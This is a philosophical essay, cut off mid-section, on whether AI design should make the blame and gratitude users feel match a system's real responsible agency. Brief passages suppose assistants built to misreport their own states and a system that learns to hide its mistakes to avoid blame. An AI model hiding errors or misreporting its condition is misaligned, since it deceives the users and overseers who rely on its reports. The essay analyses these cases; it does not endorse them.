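# Designing AI so that the blame and gratitude it invites match its actual agency

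## The policy of matching emotional reactions to moral status

The Emotional Alignment Design Policy holds that designers should give artificial systems features that draw fitting emotional reactions from users. An emotion is fitting when its target has the features the emotion presents it as having. Pity presents its target as suffering, so pity for a machine that cannot suffer is not fitting, however natural it feels. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza introduced the principle in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), and Schwitzgebel has developed it since, most fully with Jeff Sebo.

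Nearly all of that work concerns machines that seem to feel. Machines can also seem to be at fault or to deserve credit. A chatbot that apologises for a wrong answer or promises to do better invites its user to blame or forgive it, and one that announces a success invites thanks. Whether the principle should also cover blame and gratitude depends on what problem it was meant to solve and on how these reactions differ from pity and affection.

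### ASIMO, ELIZA and the passenger overboard

The 2015 paper is mainly a defence of rights for possible future machines. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if an artificial being differed from human beings in no morally relevant respect, people would owe it similar moral consideration. In their view, only psychological and social differences are morally relevant, meaning differences in how the being thinks and feels and how it relates to others. Its body and the material of its brain matter only through their effect on these. The design policy comes late in the paper, as advice for dealing with a practical difficulty. People have to judge a being's psychology from its face, movements and voice, and an engineer can build all of these into a machine that has no mind.

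Schwitzgebel had run into the difficulty at a Disneyland stage show featuring ASIMO, Honda's walking humanoid robot, which was about four feet tall. He first described the experience in a 2015 blog post, *Cute AI and the ASIMO Problem*. He expected little, having read a critique of Honda's computation-heavy approach to walking. But the robot had big round dark eyes and a nervous-looking, crouching run, and it danced, kicked soccer balls and kept up a patter with a human actor. By the end, he thought he would have been very reluctant to blow its head off with a shotgun, though he might have enjoyed doing that to his laptop. He and Garza assume that the robot was no more conscious than the laptop.

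Schwitzgebel and Garza's other case is ELIZA, a chat program from the 1960s that had no face. It imitated a non-directive psychotherapist using a small stock of response templates ("Tell me more about your family"). Some users had a powerful sense that it understood them and spent long periods chatting with it. Schwitzgebel and Garza cite developmental psychology to explain why superficial features can have this effect. From infancy, people attribute mental states much more readily to things that have eyes, seem to move towards goals, or respond in step with what one does to them. ELIZA had only the last of these features.

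They call this the ASIMO Problem, and it can occur in either direction. A cute machine with no inner life can attract concern it does not warrant, while a machine with a humanlike mind could attract too little if it has an ugly casing or a poor interface. They therefore propose a policy, which they name tentatively ("Maybe we can call this"). Under it, designers should generally avoid making things that deserve no moral consideration but that ordinary users are inclined to treat as if they did. If anyone someday builds a machine that merits a great deal of concern, it should evoke the proper range of emotional responses.

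In their example of a drastic violation, ASIMO and a human stranger both fall overboard. The robot looks real and calls out that it is dying, so a fellow passenger, who wrongly believes that it can suffer, saves it while the stranger drowns. They worry about misplaced feeling that leads people to do something terrible, or at least to sacrifice something substantial. They think stuffed animals and the Japanese helper robots of the time probably comply with the policy, because hardly anyone would sacrifice a substantial human interest for one. Paying to mend a treasured toy is usually no moral problem.

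Schwitzgebel returned to the idea in a 2023 blog post, *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, where he credits half of it to the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. Bryson holds that robots are disposable tools and that interfaces should not encourage people to see them as anything more. Schwitzgebel's half covers machines that do matter morally. If one ever deserved about as much concern as a pet cat, its interface should encourage that much concern and no more. He also argues that profit gives companies reasons to break the policy. A company that sells companion chatbots benefits from attachment because attached users keep subscribing and buy extras. A company that sold conscious artificial workers would have the opposite incentive, and might choose a dull interface so that nobody would think to protest on the workers' behalf.

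### The 2025 restatement

Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) expanded the idea from a few paragraphs into a full paper, *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, which aims to defend it and identify its difficulties. They argue that designers should make artificial entities elicit emotional reactions that appropriately reflect the entities' capacities and moral status.

Something has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. Schwitzgebel and Sebo contrast a cat with a car. People owe it to the cat to treat it well, but if they have a duty to treat a car well, they owe that duty to the car's owner. The paper's working assumption is that anything with both sentience and agency has moral status. Sentience is the capacity for conscious states such as pleasure and pain, and agency is the ability to act on desires and preferences. Readers who hold another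 theory can substitute it.

A design can then fail by drawing a reaction that is too strong, too weak, or of the wrong kind.

*Overshooting* means responding to an entity as if it had more moral status, or more capacity to fare well or badly, than it has. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a parent who feels inclined to buy luxury features for a chatbot companion with money that would be better spent on emergency dental care for the children. They are concerned about attachment strong enough to prompt such a sacrifice, not about affection for objects in general. People love stuffed animals, and some cry harder at a film than at anything in their own lives, without changing their ordinary attitudes afterward.

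*Undershooting* is the reverse. Suppose a company creates a system with all the interests, needs and vulnerabilities of a typical adult human, and houses it in a bland box with a text-only interface. The system yearns to live, but all it can display is "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N." Schwitzgebel and Sebo hope that few people would kill a child who was pleading for its life in front of them, even if doing so would raise their salary from $100,000 to $110,000. But the same people might press Y for a fairly trivial reason, even if they knew that the box held a person, because knowing this would not move them as a terrified face would.

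*Hitting the wrong target* means reacting with the wrong kind of emotion. In one example, a company builds sentient digital assistants with a human-like desire for rest and recreation. It finds that they are more effective when they misreport this desire, so it designs them to express satisfaction at the prospect of working all 168 hours of the week. The assistants therefore seem content to users when they are actually miserable.

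A written notice would not necessarily satisfy the policy, because the policy concerns users' emotions, which may not fit the system even when users' beliefs about it are accurate. Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe a non-sentient system with an expressive face and voice, labelled "I am not sentient". A user may believe the label and still feel that the system is sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sebo consider this design flawed in at least one respect, although other considerations might still make it permissible.

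The policy also assumes that someone can tell what a system's moral status is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of human-like chatbots, raises this objection and recommends that designers who are unsure avoid interfaces that encourage users to infer consciousness from human-like behaviour or from a system's reports about itself. Schwitzgebel and Sebo had anticipated the difficulty, and their answer is somewhat different. They want the design to convey any disagreement among experts. A language model asked about its own status, for example, could express uncertainty and explain the reasons for it. They want users to be appropriately unsure, rather than confident that the system has some middling status.

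The policy also allows designers to correct for known human error. If a certain kind of chatbot reliably makes people see more mind than there is, designers can tone down its human-like features to make people's reactions more accurate. It is harder to justify toning the features down so far that people see less mind than there is, in order to avoid the dangerous effects of an accurate reaction, because that arguably amounts to deception. The paper takes no position on whether designers may ever do so.

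### Strawson on resentment and gratitude

Blame and gratitude are responses to what somebody does and why, whereas the emotions discussed so far are mostly responses to how things go, or seem to go, for a machine. The classic account of blame and gratitude is P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture to the British Academy. Its stated subject is whether moral responsibility could survive the truth of determinism, roughly the thesis that prior causes fix everything people do. Strawson says he does not know exactly what that thesis is, and starts instead from commonplaces about how people feel when others treat them well or badly.

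Suppose someone treads on your hand. It may hurt just as much if they did it by accident while trying to help you as if they did it out of contempt, but you will generally resent it only in the second case. Gratitude works the same way. When someone's action benefits you, you have reason to be grateful only if they meant to benefit you out of goodwill. Strawson calls these responses *reactive attitudes*. They include resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, along with the indignation people feel on behalf of others and the guilt they feel about themselves. In having any of these attitudes, people treat the target as a participant in human relationships, someone from whom they can demand a reasonable degree of regard.

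Strawson then distinguishes two kinds of plea that make resentment subside. Pleas such as "He didn't mean to" and "He was pushed" show that this particular injury involved no ill will, but they leave the man a fully responsible agent, as open to resentment as anyone for what he does tomorrow. Pleas such as "He's only a child" change how one sees the person, and tend to suspend the whole range of reactive attitudes towards him. Strawson calls the attitude that replaces them the objective attitude (also known as the *objective stance*). It means regarding a person as someone to understand and manage, and perhaps to treat or train, without resentment or gratitude.

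The objective stance leaves room for fear, pity and even some kinds of love. But Strawson says that you can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with someone you regard wholly objectively. Adults sometimes take this stance towards one another too, out of curiosity or for relief from the strains of involvement, though they cannot keep it up for long. He admits that the contrast between the objective and involved attitudes is crude. Parents of young children can hold neither in a pure form, and they shift gradually from one to the other as the child becomes able to answer for their actions.

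People sometimes resent machines, even though the objective stance, which treats a jammed printer as a problem to fix, might seem the only sensible one. In "Rage Against the Machine" (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Elizabeth Cargile Williams recalls being incensed at a supermarket self-checkout that kept locking up as though she were stealing, and coming to resent LinkedIn for its notifications. Williams doubts that such feelings are always aimed at the designers alone, and proposes a stance between Strawson's two, in which people appraise a machine's conduct without holding it fully responsible. On this view, full responsibility requires that the two parties be able to reason with each other and contest the norms that bind them both. Williams judged that the ChatGPT of early 2023 could not yet do so, but the same requirement can be applied to later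 systems.

### Being owed something and being answerable for something

Moral status and responsibility are easy to confuse because ordinary adults, the standard example of both, have both. A cat has only moral status. People owe it decent treatment, and they may be upset if it kills a songbird, but it makes no sense to demand that it justify itself. A newborn child also has moral status without responsibility, although people owe it far more than they owe a cat. A being must matter for its own sake to be *owed* something, whereas being *answerable* for something requires the capacities that make someone a fitting target of blame or gratitude for what they do. Together, these capacities make up *responsible agency*. (Philosophers distinguish several senses of responsibility, but this rough idea is enough here.) Responsible agency requires much more than "agency" in Schwitzgebel and Sebo's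 sense, which a cat has because it acts on its desires and preferences.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo discuss blame briefly while explaining what makes an emotion appropriate. They write that when a baby spills juice on your rug, frustration may be appropriate, but resentment, which they identify as one of Strawson's reactive attitudes, would not be. A baby cannot yet reason ethically about the consequences of its behaviour, so it makes no sense to blame it. Frustration requires only that something has gone wrong, while resentment requires someone who could have shown more regard for you or your rug.

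The example doesn't fit well with the failures the paper later describes. A person who resents the baby is mistaken about its responsible agency, but need not have overrated its moral status or its capacity for pleasure and pain, or mistaken its happiness for misery. Yet Schwitzgebel and Sebo explain overshooting and undershooting in terms of welfare and moral status, and their cases of the wrong target all involve misreading how a being feels. The policy's general wording is broader. It covers "capacities" as well as moral status, and these presumably include the capacity to reason ethically, but Schwitzgebel and Sebo do not pursue this. The rest of the paper deals with empathy, attachment and neglect, and the shared emotions they hope for at the end are awe, joy and sadness.

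The earlier statements of the policy offer no more help, since both are about how much concern a machine should attract. Designers will therefore find a developed answer in this literature about whether a robot should plead for help when its battery runs low. To decide whether a program should apologise, or accept thanks for a job done well, they have only the word "capacities" and a remark about a baby, and they have to work out what that word covers.

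## Whether the policy should cover blame and gratitude

A few researchers have suggested in passing that the policy should cover responsibility as well as moral status. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a survey of how people in the United States perceive various machines, suggests that the safest approach may be to design a system so that people attribute moral agency and moral patiency to it only as far as it really has them. (Moral agency is roughly responsible agency, and moral patiency is another name for moral status.) The paper credits this approach to Schwitzgebel and Garza, although their policy was about moral status. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), another survey, lists attributing too much or too little agency to a machine, including moral agency, as design risks separate from attributing too much or too little feeling.

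Nobody seems to have given a step-by-step argument for extending the policy to blame and gratitude, so we have to reconstruct one. Most of it comes from Schwitzgebel and Sebo's case for the original policy, and the account of blame comes from Strawson.

1. An emotion can fit its target or fail to fit it.
2. Resentment and gratitude are emotions of this kind, and they fit only a target that can answer for what it does.
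3. The design of a machine affects whether people feel resentment or gratitude towards it.
4. People act on these feelings, and when the feelings do not fit, the actions can harm someone who matters morally.
5. When all of this is true of an emotion, designers have a reason to build machines that draw it where it fits and not where it doesn't.

So designers have a reason to follow the *extended policy*, which is to match the blame and gratitude that a machine invites to what it can actually answer for. Other reasons can outweigh this one. Schwitzgebel and Sebo likewise call the original policy one important factor among many.

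Anyone who accepts the original policy already accepts that emotions can fit or fail to fit. Whether an emotion fits is a separate question from whether it is useful. Some philosophers argue that blaming a machine could do good even if the machine did not deserve it, and someone who agrees with them can still accept that the blame would not fit.

### What resentment requires of its target

The argument is about blame as an emotion directed at someone, such as the resentment a person feels toward a neighbour who lied to them. People use the word in other ways too. A plumber who blames the frost for a burst pipe means only that the frost caused it. An insurer who puts 30% of the blame for a collision on one driver is making a judgement, possibly without any emotion.

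A policy about emotions would leave a gap, because a person could calmly conclude that an AI system was at fault. Schwitzgebel and Sebo notice a similar gap between what people feel about a machine's moral status and what they believe about it. They suggest that designers may eventually need a broader policy that covers beliefs, desires and intentions as well as emotions. The gap is wider for blame than for pity, because studies of blame often ask people to rate or divide fault, which measures judgement more directly than it measures resentment.

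Blame, as an emotion, includes a wish for sincere acknowledgement from its target. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) discuss customers who complain to a company and find themselves talking to a chatbot. These customers want a remedy, perhaps a refund, but they also want an acknowledgement that the company has wronged them, which is worth having only if it is sincere. Van der Rijt and his colleagues think the chatbot can provide the refund and say "I'm very sorry that this happened", but cannot have the attitude those words express. They admit that human helpdesk staff often recite company policy like robots, but staff are at least able to mean an apology.

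They may be wrong about what chatbots can do, now or later, but their example still shows how resentment differs from pity. A resentful customer treats the other party as someone who can understand a complaint and see that it is justified. To pity an injured animal, you only need to think it is suffering.

### An infant, an adult, a corporation and a hammer

Infants and cats can feel, but they can't answer for their actions. Most people would say the same of dogs. However, the philosopher John Sullins, whose view the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, considers a guide dog morally praiseworthy in itself, and so responsible to some degree. He sees a parallel with robots that work closely with people. But people can admire a guide dog's work without considering the dog responsible. They can say "good dog" to reinforce its training or express affection without assuming that it could justify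 leading its owner into traffic.

An ordinary adult can feel pain and be responsible for their actions, and uses the same face and voice to express pain and to apologise. The human-like features that engineers give a machine therefore tend to suggest both capacities, whether or not the machine has either.

Some theorists think a corporation can answer for its actions but cannot feel. Respondents in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* largely agreed, giving a corporation very high ratings for moral agency and low ones for the capacity to feel pain and pleasure. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compares AI systems to corporations because people treat corporations as things that can act, intend and deserve blame.

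A hammer deserves neither blame nor gratitude. It makes sense to be annoyed when its head flies off, but any resentment should go to whoever made it badly or left it out in the rain.

The corporation is the most disputed of these cases. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* argues that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame. If so, an unconscious machine could never deserve blame, however well it reasoned, and neither could a corporation considered apart from its members. *Robots and reactive attitudes* (Antill, 2024) argues that reactive attitudes such as love could still be appropriate toward a sophisticated AI system without consciousness.

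The argument for the extended policy doesn't depend on settling this dispute. Even if only conscious beings can be responsible, consciousness isn't enough, since infants are conscious but not responsible. A designer who somehow established that a machine was conscious would still have to find out whether it could be responsible for its actions.

As a result, the same feature can give people an accurate impression of an AI's feelings and a misleading one of its responsibility. Suppose a household robot with roughly the inner life of a dog whimpers when its leg catches in a door, and people respond with fitting sympathy. Later it knocks over a vase, whimpers again, and says that it is so sorry and should have been more careful. Sympathy may still be fitting, but forgiveness isn't, because the robot can't take care in the sense that the apology implies. A machine like the theorists' corporation,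 by contrast, could accurately state that it accepted responsibility, but a trembling voice would wrongly suggest that it had feelings.

A *sentience cue* is a feature that leads people to respond to a system as if it could feel, and an *accountability cue* is one that leads them to respond as if it could deserve blame or thanks. The robot's whimper is a sentience cue and its "I should have been more careful" is an accountability cue, though a feature can be both.

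There is some evidence that people confuse the capacity to feel with moral agency when they think about machines. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, 975 people each rated about half of 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems, on scales from 0 to 100. When respondents gave an AI system ten more points for the capacity to feel pain and pleasure, they tended to give it about 2.6 more points for moral agency. Ten more points for planning and self-control went with about 2.8 more. For animals, people, objects and other non-AI entities, the capacity to feel made practically no difference to ratings of moral agency once planning and self-control were taken into account.

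A machine that seems to feel may also seem more blameworthy. The evidence for this is weak because it is only a correlation, and the two kinds of rating together explained about 11% of the variation in moral agency among the AI systems. An experiment comparing two versions of a robot, one that whimpers and one that doesn't, would be a much better test.

### How far "capacities" already covers the case

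Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy already covers blame if the word "capacities" is taken literally, because the ability to reason ethically is a capacity. On this reading, the extended policy only spells out what the 2025 wording implies.

But Schwitzgebel and Sebo discuss the kind of agency that a cat has. A system with that kind of agency may or may not be able to understand a complaint or give reasons for what it did. Near the end of the paper, they list "the virtues and vices of moral agents" among the topics that raise similar questions, but they don't discuss it further.

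The double use of "agency" could cause trouble in practice. Schwitzgebel and Sebo say that a system that probably has agency but probably isn't sentient should ideally be designed to suggest agency and not sentience, so that users can see which capacity is in doubt. This is sensible advice about moral status, but a machine that looks as if it is pursuing its own goals may also look as if it could be at fault for them. In the survey, the AI systems that people rated higher for planning and self-control also tended to get higher ratings for moral agency. A designer could therefore follow the advice and end up with a system that attracts undeserved blame.

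The policy's wording leaves room for blame and gratitude but doesn't include a way to apply it to them. A designer who wants to apply the policy to blame has to ask what the system can be held responsible for, as well as whether it can feel and whether it has goals.

### Whether design makes a difference

People swear at printers, which have no face, voice or name. If people will blame machines however they are designed, a policy about designing for blame seems pointless.

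Some of this anger isn't aimed at the machine. Williams writes on the Blog of the APA that a supermarket's self-checkout fairly directly reflects the company's interest in preventing theft. A customer who resents being treated as a thief may be resenting the supermarket, and that could be entirely fitting.

Some misplaced blame will remain, but designers can affect how much. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Mirages*, accept that some anthropomorphism is inevitable in systems that hold conversations, but add that design choices, conscious or not, affect how much people personify them. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* recommends that where anthropomorphism is hard to prevent, designers should steer it towards a helpful picture of the system. The original policy faces the same difficulty, since children get attached to toys that nobody designed to be lovable.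 That does not justify building a robot that begs for its life.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, make a similar case about organisations. They argue that "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility disappears once a public body starts using AI, are not inevitable but result from decisions about the technology and the institution that uses it. On this view, interface design addresses only part of the problem.

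The effect of design is harder to estimate. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* reports average moral agency ratings ranging from 23 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 55 for a Tesla with Full Self-Driving, about the same as a chimpanzee. An adult human scored 94. But these products differ in far more than their interfaces. A car can kill someone, and the paper suggests the severity of possible harm as an explanation. The measure may also have favoured the car, because it averaged a question about deserving to be held responsible with one about how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person. Some respondents may have answered the second by thinking about how terrible a car crash is.

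*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) comes closer to a test, because its experiments varied how much agency an AI system had in a story. Blame for the AI and its human user differed between the low- and medium-agency versions, while blame for the developer did not. But agency here concerns what the system does, and a designer doesn't change that by changing an apology or a tone of voice.

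People also differ in how open they are to blaming a machine. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that whether people directed reactive attitudes at an AI system depended most on whether they thought blaming machines was a suitable response to the harm. Those who rejected the idea mostly did not blame the system. An apologetic chatbot may therefore have little effect on them but a large effect on someone who has never thought about the matter.

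This casts little doubt on the claim that design affects blame, but it suggests that the effect of any one feature could be small and that a designer would have to measure it. Researchers already give design advice that assumes the effect is real. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper about robot errors and social identity, argues that if blame among people follows differences in power, people will carry the same pattern over to robots. It recommends making robots look less like particular groups of people and using robot apologies cautiously.

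### Whether gratitude does any harm

Blame can upset someone, but thanking a chatbot seems polite or playful. If misplaced gratitude harms nobody, the argument justifies the policy only for blame.

Van der Rijt and colleagues argue that thanking a machine can harm the person who does it. They agree that a casual "thank you" to a toaster is harmless, but ask the reader to imagine someone insisting that you thank the toaster and sound as if you mean it, or an employer requiring staff to ask the cafeteria fridge nicely to keep their lunch fresh. They compare these cases to the legend of Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula wanted to make a consul. In their telling, Caligula also tried to make the senators heed the horse's opinions and advice. They think that a horse in the senate is funny, but that being forced to treat it as an equal is humiliating.

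Their explanation comes from a theory that human dignity is a standing people have in relation to one another. When you recognise someone's right to make moral claims on you, you normally expect them to recognise yours. A horse cannot do this, and in their view a chatbot cannot either. If you recognise the chatbot's standing anyway, you give it an authority over you that you do not have over it, which amounts to submission. They add that people increasingly have no practical way to avoid chatbots, so treating chatbots this way is less optional than it looks.

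The explanation works better for the fridge than for ordinary politeness. If you thank a stranger for holding a door, you acknowledge a kindness, but you don't put yourself under the stranger's authority. It is hard to see why typing "thanks" to a chatbot out of habit should put you under its authority. The argument also assumes that people have duties to themselves, which many readers will not accept. It seems strongest where a company pushes people to display gratitude, and designers control whether that happens.

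Other reasons to care are plainer but more speculative. Gratitude makes people want to return a favour, so a user who feels indebted to a companion chatbot might keep paying for it when they would rather stop. Gratitude also gives credit, so if a program announces that it found a clever solution that came from a volunteer's documentation, the volunteer gets no thanks. Van der Rijt and colleagues make the related point that someone who gives advice normally takes some responsibility for it, and can expect thanks or blame depending on how it turns out. A chatbot that recommends a course of action in its own name therefore invites both reactions, much more than one that lists what other people have found helpful.

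Most of these harms would be small, and the case for covering gratitude is weaker than the case for covering blame. A condition in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* deals with this difference. Schwitzgebel and Garza thought that mistakes about a machine's moral status mattered when they endangered "the well-being or autonomy" of someone who counts morally, so they did not object to stuffed animals. If the extended policy has the same condition, it will exempt nearly all polite thanks and most swearing at printers.

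### Who pays for the mistake

The 2015 condition does not require that the machine can be harmed, as long as the mistake puts someone else at risk. So it matters who that person is likely to be, and blame differs from pity in this respect.

Misplaced compassion mostly harms the person who feels it and those who depend on them. A parent who buys luxuries for a chatbot runs short of money, and the children go without dental care. Misplaced compassion can also harm a stranger, as when the robot ASIMO and a passenger fall overboard and someone rescues ASIMO instead, but people rarely have to make that choice.

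When people look for someone to blame, there is usually already a victim, and often several people or companies that might have prevented the harm. A machine that looks responsible becomes another candidate for blame, although it cannot compensate the victim. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that the more people humanise AI systems, the easier it becomes for their creators to dodge responsibility. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an extreme version, in which companies evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". It also mentions calls to punish AI systems, for instance by deleting a "rogue" chatbot, which could satisfy the public while leaving the people in control unpunished.

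The evidence that AI systems absorb blame that would otherwise fall on people is mixed. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, people who blamed the AI system also blamed its developers more, which counts against this idea. But when Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) told mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that an AI system could not legally be at fault, its share of the fault often went to the user or the victim. People's willingness to blame the company may depend on whether they think they are dividing a limited amount of fault, as jurors do when they assign percentages, or expressing how angry they are with everyone involved.

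Even mistaken blame can have lasting effects if enough people share it. *Guilty Artificial Minds* points out that people's habit of blaming machines would not prove that machines deserve blame. But because blame is a social practice, a widespread habit could still come to matter morally and legally.

Like the original policy, the extended one also applies to designs that invite too little blame or gratitude. Suppose that someone eventually builds a machine that can understand a complaint, reason about it and change its conduct in response. If its interface is as bland as a tax form, the people it wrongs may never think to ask for an explanation they could have demanded. The machine will lose something too if it has interests, since nobody will thank it or treat it as a party to an agreement. Designers who care only about preventing undeserved blame would miss this mistake.

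### Whether this is paternalistic

If an adult wants to resent a chatbot, or feels better for having forgiven one, it may seem condescending for a designer to decide what they should feel.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo take this objection to the original policy seriously. Liberal societies let adults smoke cigars and overeat, and emotional risks that people take knowingly might deserve the same tolerance. They suggest that perhaps the state should let companies sell emotionally misaligned systems to adults, with clear labels, but not to children. Further regulation might be necessary if these systems significantly harmed other people. A company can still deserve moral criticism for selling a legal product.

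Their tolerance covers less when applied to blame, because so much of it depends on users risking only themselves. A private grudge against a chatbot is rather like the cigar, in that only the user is at risk. But when a patient blames a clinic's scheduling software for a missed appointment and drops a complaint about the clinic's understaffing, the next patient, who never agreed to that risk, may suffer for it.

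The objection also assumes that leaving a misleading cue in place respects the user's freedom. The philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani argues otherwise. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* presents her argument, talking to conversational AI tends to give people false beliefs about its human-like attributes, and these beliefs undermine autonomy. People apply norms that belong between persons, and their actions then fail to reflect what they intend. For example, a customer who wants a company to change its practices might let the matter drop after its chatbot apologizes gracefully, because carrying on would feel rude.

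The danger of misplaced blame and gratitude is greatest when people don't know they are dealing with a machine. *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (2024), an essay on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, cites a 2023 study in which users could tell human conversation partners from AI only 60% of the time. A customer who mistakes an AI for a human may resent a nonexistent employee.

Marchegiani's argument is about false beliefs, so it doesn't cover people who know a chatbot is not to blame and resent it anyway. For them the best reply is more practical. A designer has to write some error message, and any wording will affect how people feel. Removing an unearned "I take full responsibility" leaves users as free as before to get angry at the chatbot.

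### Playing along

People also blame and thank characters they know are unreal. Schwitzgebel and Sebo make an exception for fiction and role-play, so it can be fine to mourn an AI companion as you would a film character, as long as your ordinary attitudes return when the fiction ends. If the companion is not sentient, your feelings about it the next day should reflect that.

The same test works well for blame inside a game. Cicero, one of the systems in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, plays Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. It is fine for a player whom Cicero has betrayed to be furious until the game ends. If the player is still telling people a week later that Cicero is dishonest, the fiction has failed to keep the blame within the game.

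But much of the blame that matters arises outside any game. When a booking system loses a reservation, the traveller has nowhere to sleep, and the system's apology may affect whether they ask for a refund. Even a traveller who treats the conversation as theatre has to deal with the consequences after it ends.

Companion chatbots are a harder case, since many of their users probably know they are pretending. Van der Rijt and colleagues think this doesn't excuse the design, because companies often advertise these products as able to give real friendship and support, and users who know better may still slip into the illusion from time to time. Schwitzgebel and Sebo likewise say that role-play depends on a shared understanding and a way to opt out, such as a safe word, and that designers may have to build these in.

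*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports two suggestions from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. A chatbot could occasionally break character to remind users that it is an AI system playing a role. Developers could also borrow from role-playing games and regularly invite users to change the character's personality traits. A user who had chosen a low warmth setting would find it difficult to hold a grudge against a companion for being cold.

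Schwitzgebel and Garza allowed one more exception, in a footnote about children's toys. They thought a toy that seems to have feelings could be partly justified if it helped a child learn to care about others, provided the child later came to see that the toy was not a serious object of moral concern. The same defence could apply to a doll that says sorry for knocking over the blocks. It might teach a three-year-old how to accept an apology, as long as the child eventually learns that the doll had nothing to apologise for.

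## Whether blaming a machine is useful even if it is undeserved

Some philosophers think blaming an AI system can do people good even if the system doesn't deserve it, much as accepting a doll's apology can. If they are right, a designer who removes the features that attract blame may also remove this benefit.

This objection to the extended policy is serious because someone can accept most of the argument for the policy and still think designers should leave people's resentment alone.

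### What blame does for people

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) mostly set aside whether an AI system can be blameworthy, though with Schulte they argue elsewhere that it can be, in one sense. They ask whether blaming one makes sense, given what blame does for people. People have a reason to blame a new kind of thing, they argue, if doing so would still serve enough of blame's useful functions.

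They mean systems that can act on goals and on a picture of how things are, which is roughly the agency a cat has. They assume that many existing AI systems qualify. They use "blame" broadly, to cover open anger, silent resentment and even calmly unfriending someone.

Altehenger and Menges think retribution is the one function of blame that does not carry over to machines. Giving a guilty party what it deserves means harming it, and they find it hard to see how blame could harm a system that feels no pain and probably has no desires that blame would frustrate. They don't count this as a loss, because they doubt there is anything good about a guilty party being harmed.

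Blame also changes the behaviour of its target, and it might one day do this for machines. A system could pass on the blame it receives to a human supervisor, who would reprogram it if the criticism seemed right. Or it could learn from blame directly, after training on a large collection of blaming responses. Altehenger and Menges think a machine might even learn from blame better than a person does, since weakness of will wouldn't stop it from acting on the lesson and a well-programmed machine wouldn't start blaming others in return. That may be too hopeful, because a system that learns to reduce the blame it receives could learn to hide its mistakes instead of making fewer.

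The remaining functions depend much less on the machine. Blame starts conversations about what went wrong. Altehenger and Menges thought that the AI systems of the time could not take part in such conversations, because they could not explain or justify their decisions. But people also discuss the wrongs of long-dead slaveholders and learn from doing so. In their main example, a self-driving car prioritizes getting its customers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians who blame the car can work out together how cars ought to drive. They can also protest and put on record that their safety matters, much as people protest against a dictator who will never hear about it.

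Blame also sends a signal to bystanders. If a robot waiter served white customers first, a diner who reacted angrily would show everyone present which norms she held, and show the neglected customers that someone was on their side.

Finally, blame helps people manage relationships. Altehenger and Menges take this idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that blaming someone is roughly recognizing that a relationship is damaged and adjusting one's attitudes accordingly. They imagine an AI system that replaces a butler and draws up good staff plans for a long time, then starts neglecting them to search the internet for deals. Its users stop relying on it and order a new one. Altehenger and Menges count this as blame and compare it to donors giving less to a charity that has misused their money.

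These considerations give us a *pro tanto* reason to blame AI systems, meaning a reason that others can outweigh. It might be outweighed by the danger that blaming the machine lets its designer or manufacturer off too easily. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) provide evidence of this danger in *Who's to Blame?*, where they found that blame towards a human or a machine reduced blame towards the other party. Altehenger and Menges accept that people should sometimes blame only the company, but note that in some cases nobody else will be blameworthy. Occasionally, it may be worth blaming the machine even if this reduces blame towards the real culprit, for instance when a victim needs support on the spot and the culprit isn't there.

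This argument threatens the extended policy less than it seems to. Altehenger and Menges say that blame is *fully* appropriate only when its target is blameworthy, where "fully" includes being fitting and deserved. The argument for the policy needs only that. Several of the functions would also work at least as well with a different target. Pedestrians can protest the car's priorities by blaming the manufacturer, which can change them. People can also replace a bad planning program without resentment, as they would a bad toaster.

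The diner in the restaurant is a better case, because nobody from the robot's manufacturer is there to hear the complaint. But the extended policy applies to designers and doesn't require the diner to keep quiet. The robot's conduct can be outrageous even if the robot doesn't look guilty.

### Blame as evidence of what went wrong

Killoran and Park (2026) defend blame on different grounds in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion piece in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They deny that AI systems can be responsible for anything, since responsibility requires a capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair, and they think that treating an AI system as responsible gives institutions an excuse. But they object to dismissing public blame as scapegoating, because it often shows that something has failed in the software or in the people and rules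 around it. They call blame "telemetry", the engineering term for data that equipment sends back from a distance.

Their main example is a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer. The families of deceased patients allege that an algorithm called nH Predict systematically denied care that physicians had approved. They also allege that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

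Killoran and Park sort blame for AI systems into three types, which they call ignorance, diminished control and condemnation. These types might help an investigator. Suppose another insurer's program recommends that it stop paying for a man's stay in a rehabilitation clinic. The insurer stops paying, and three people blame the program.

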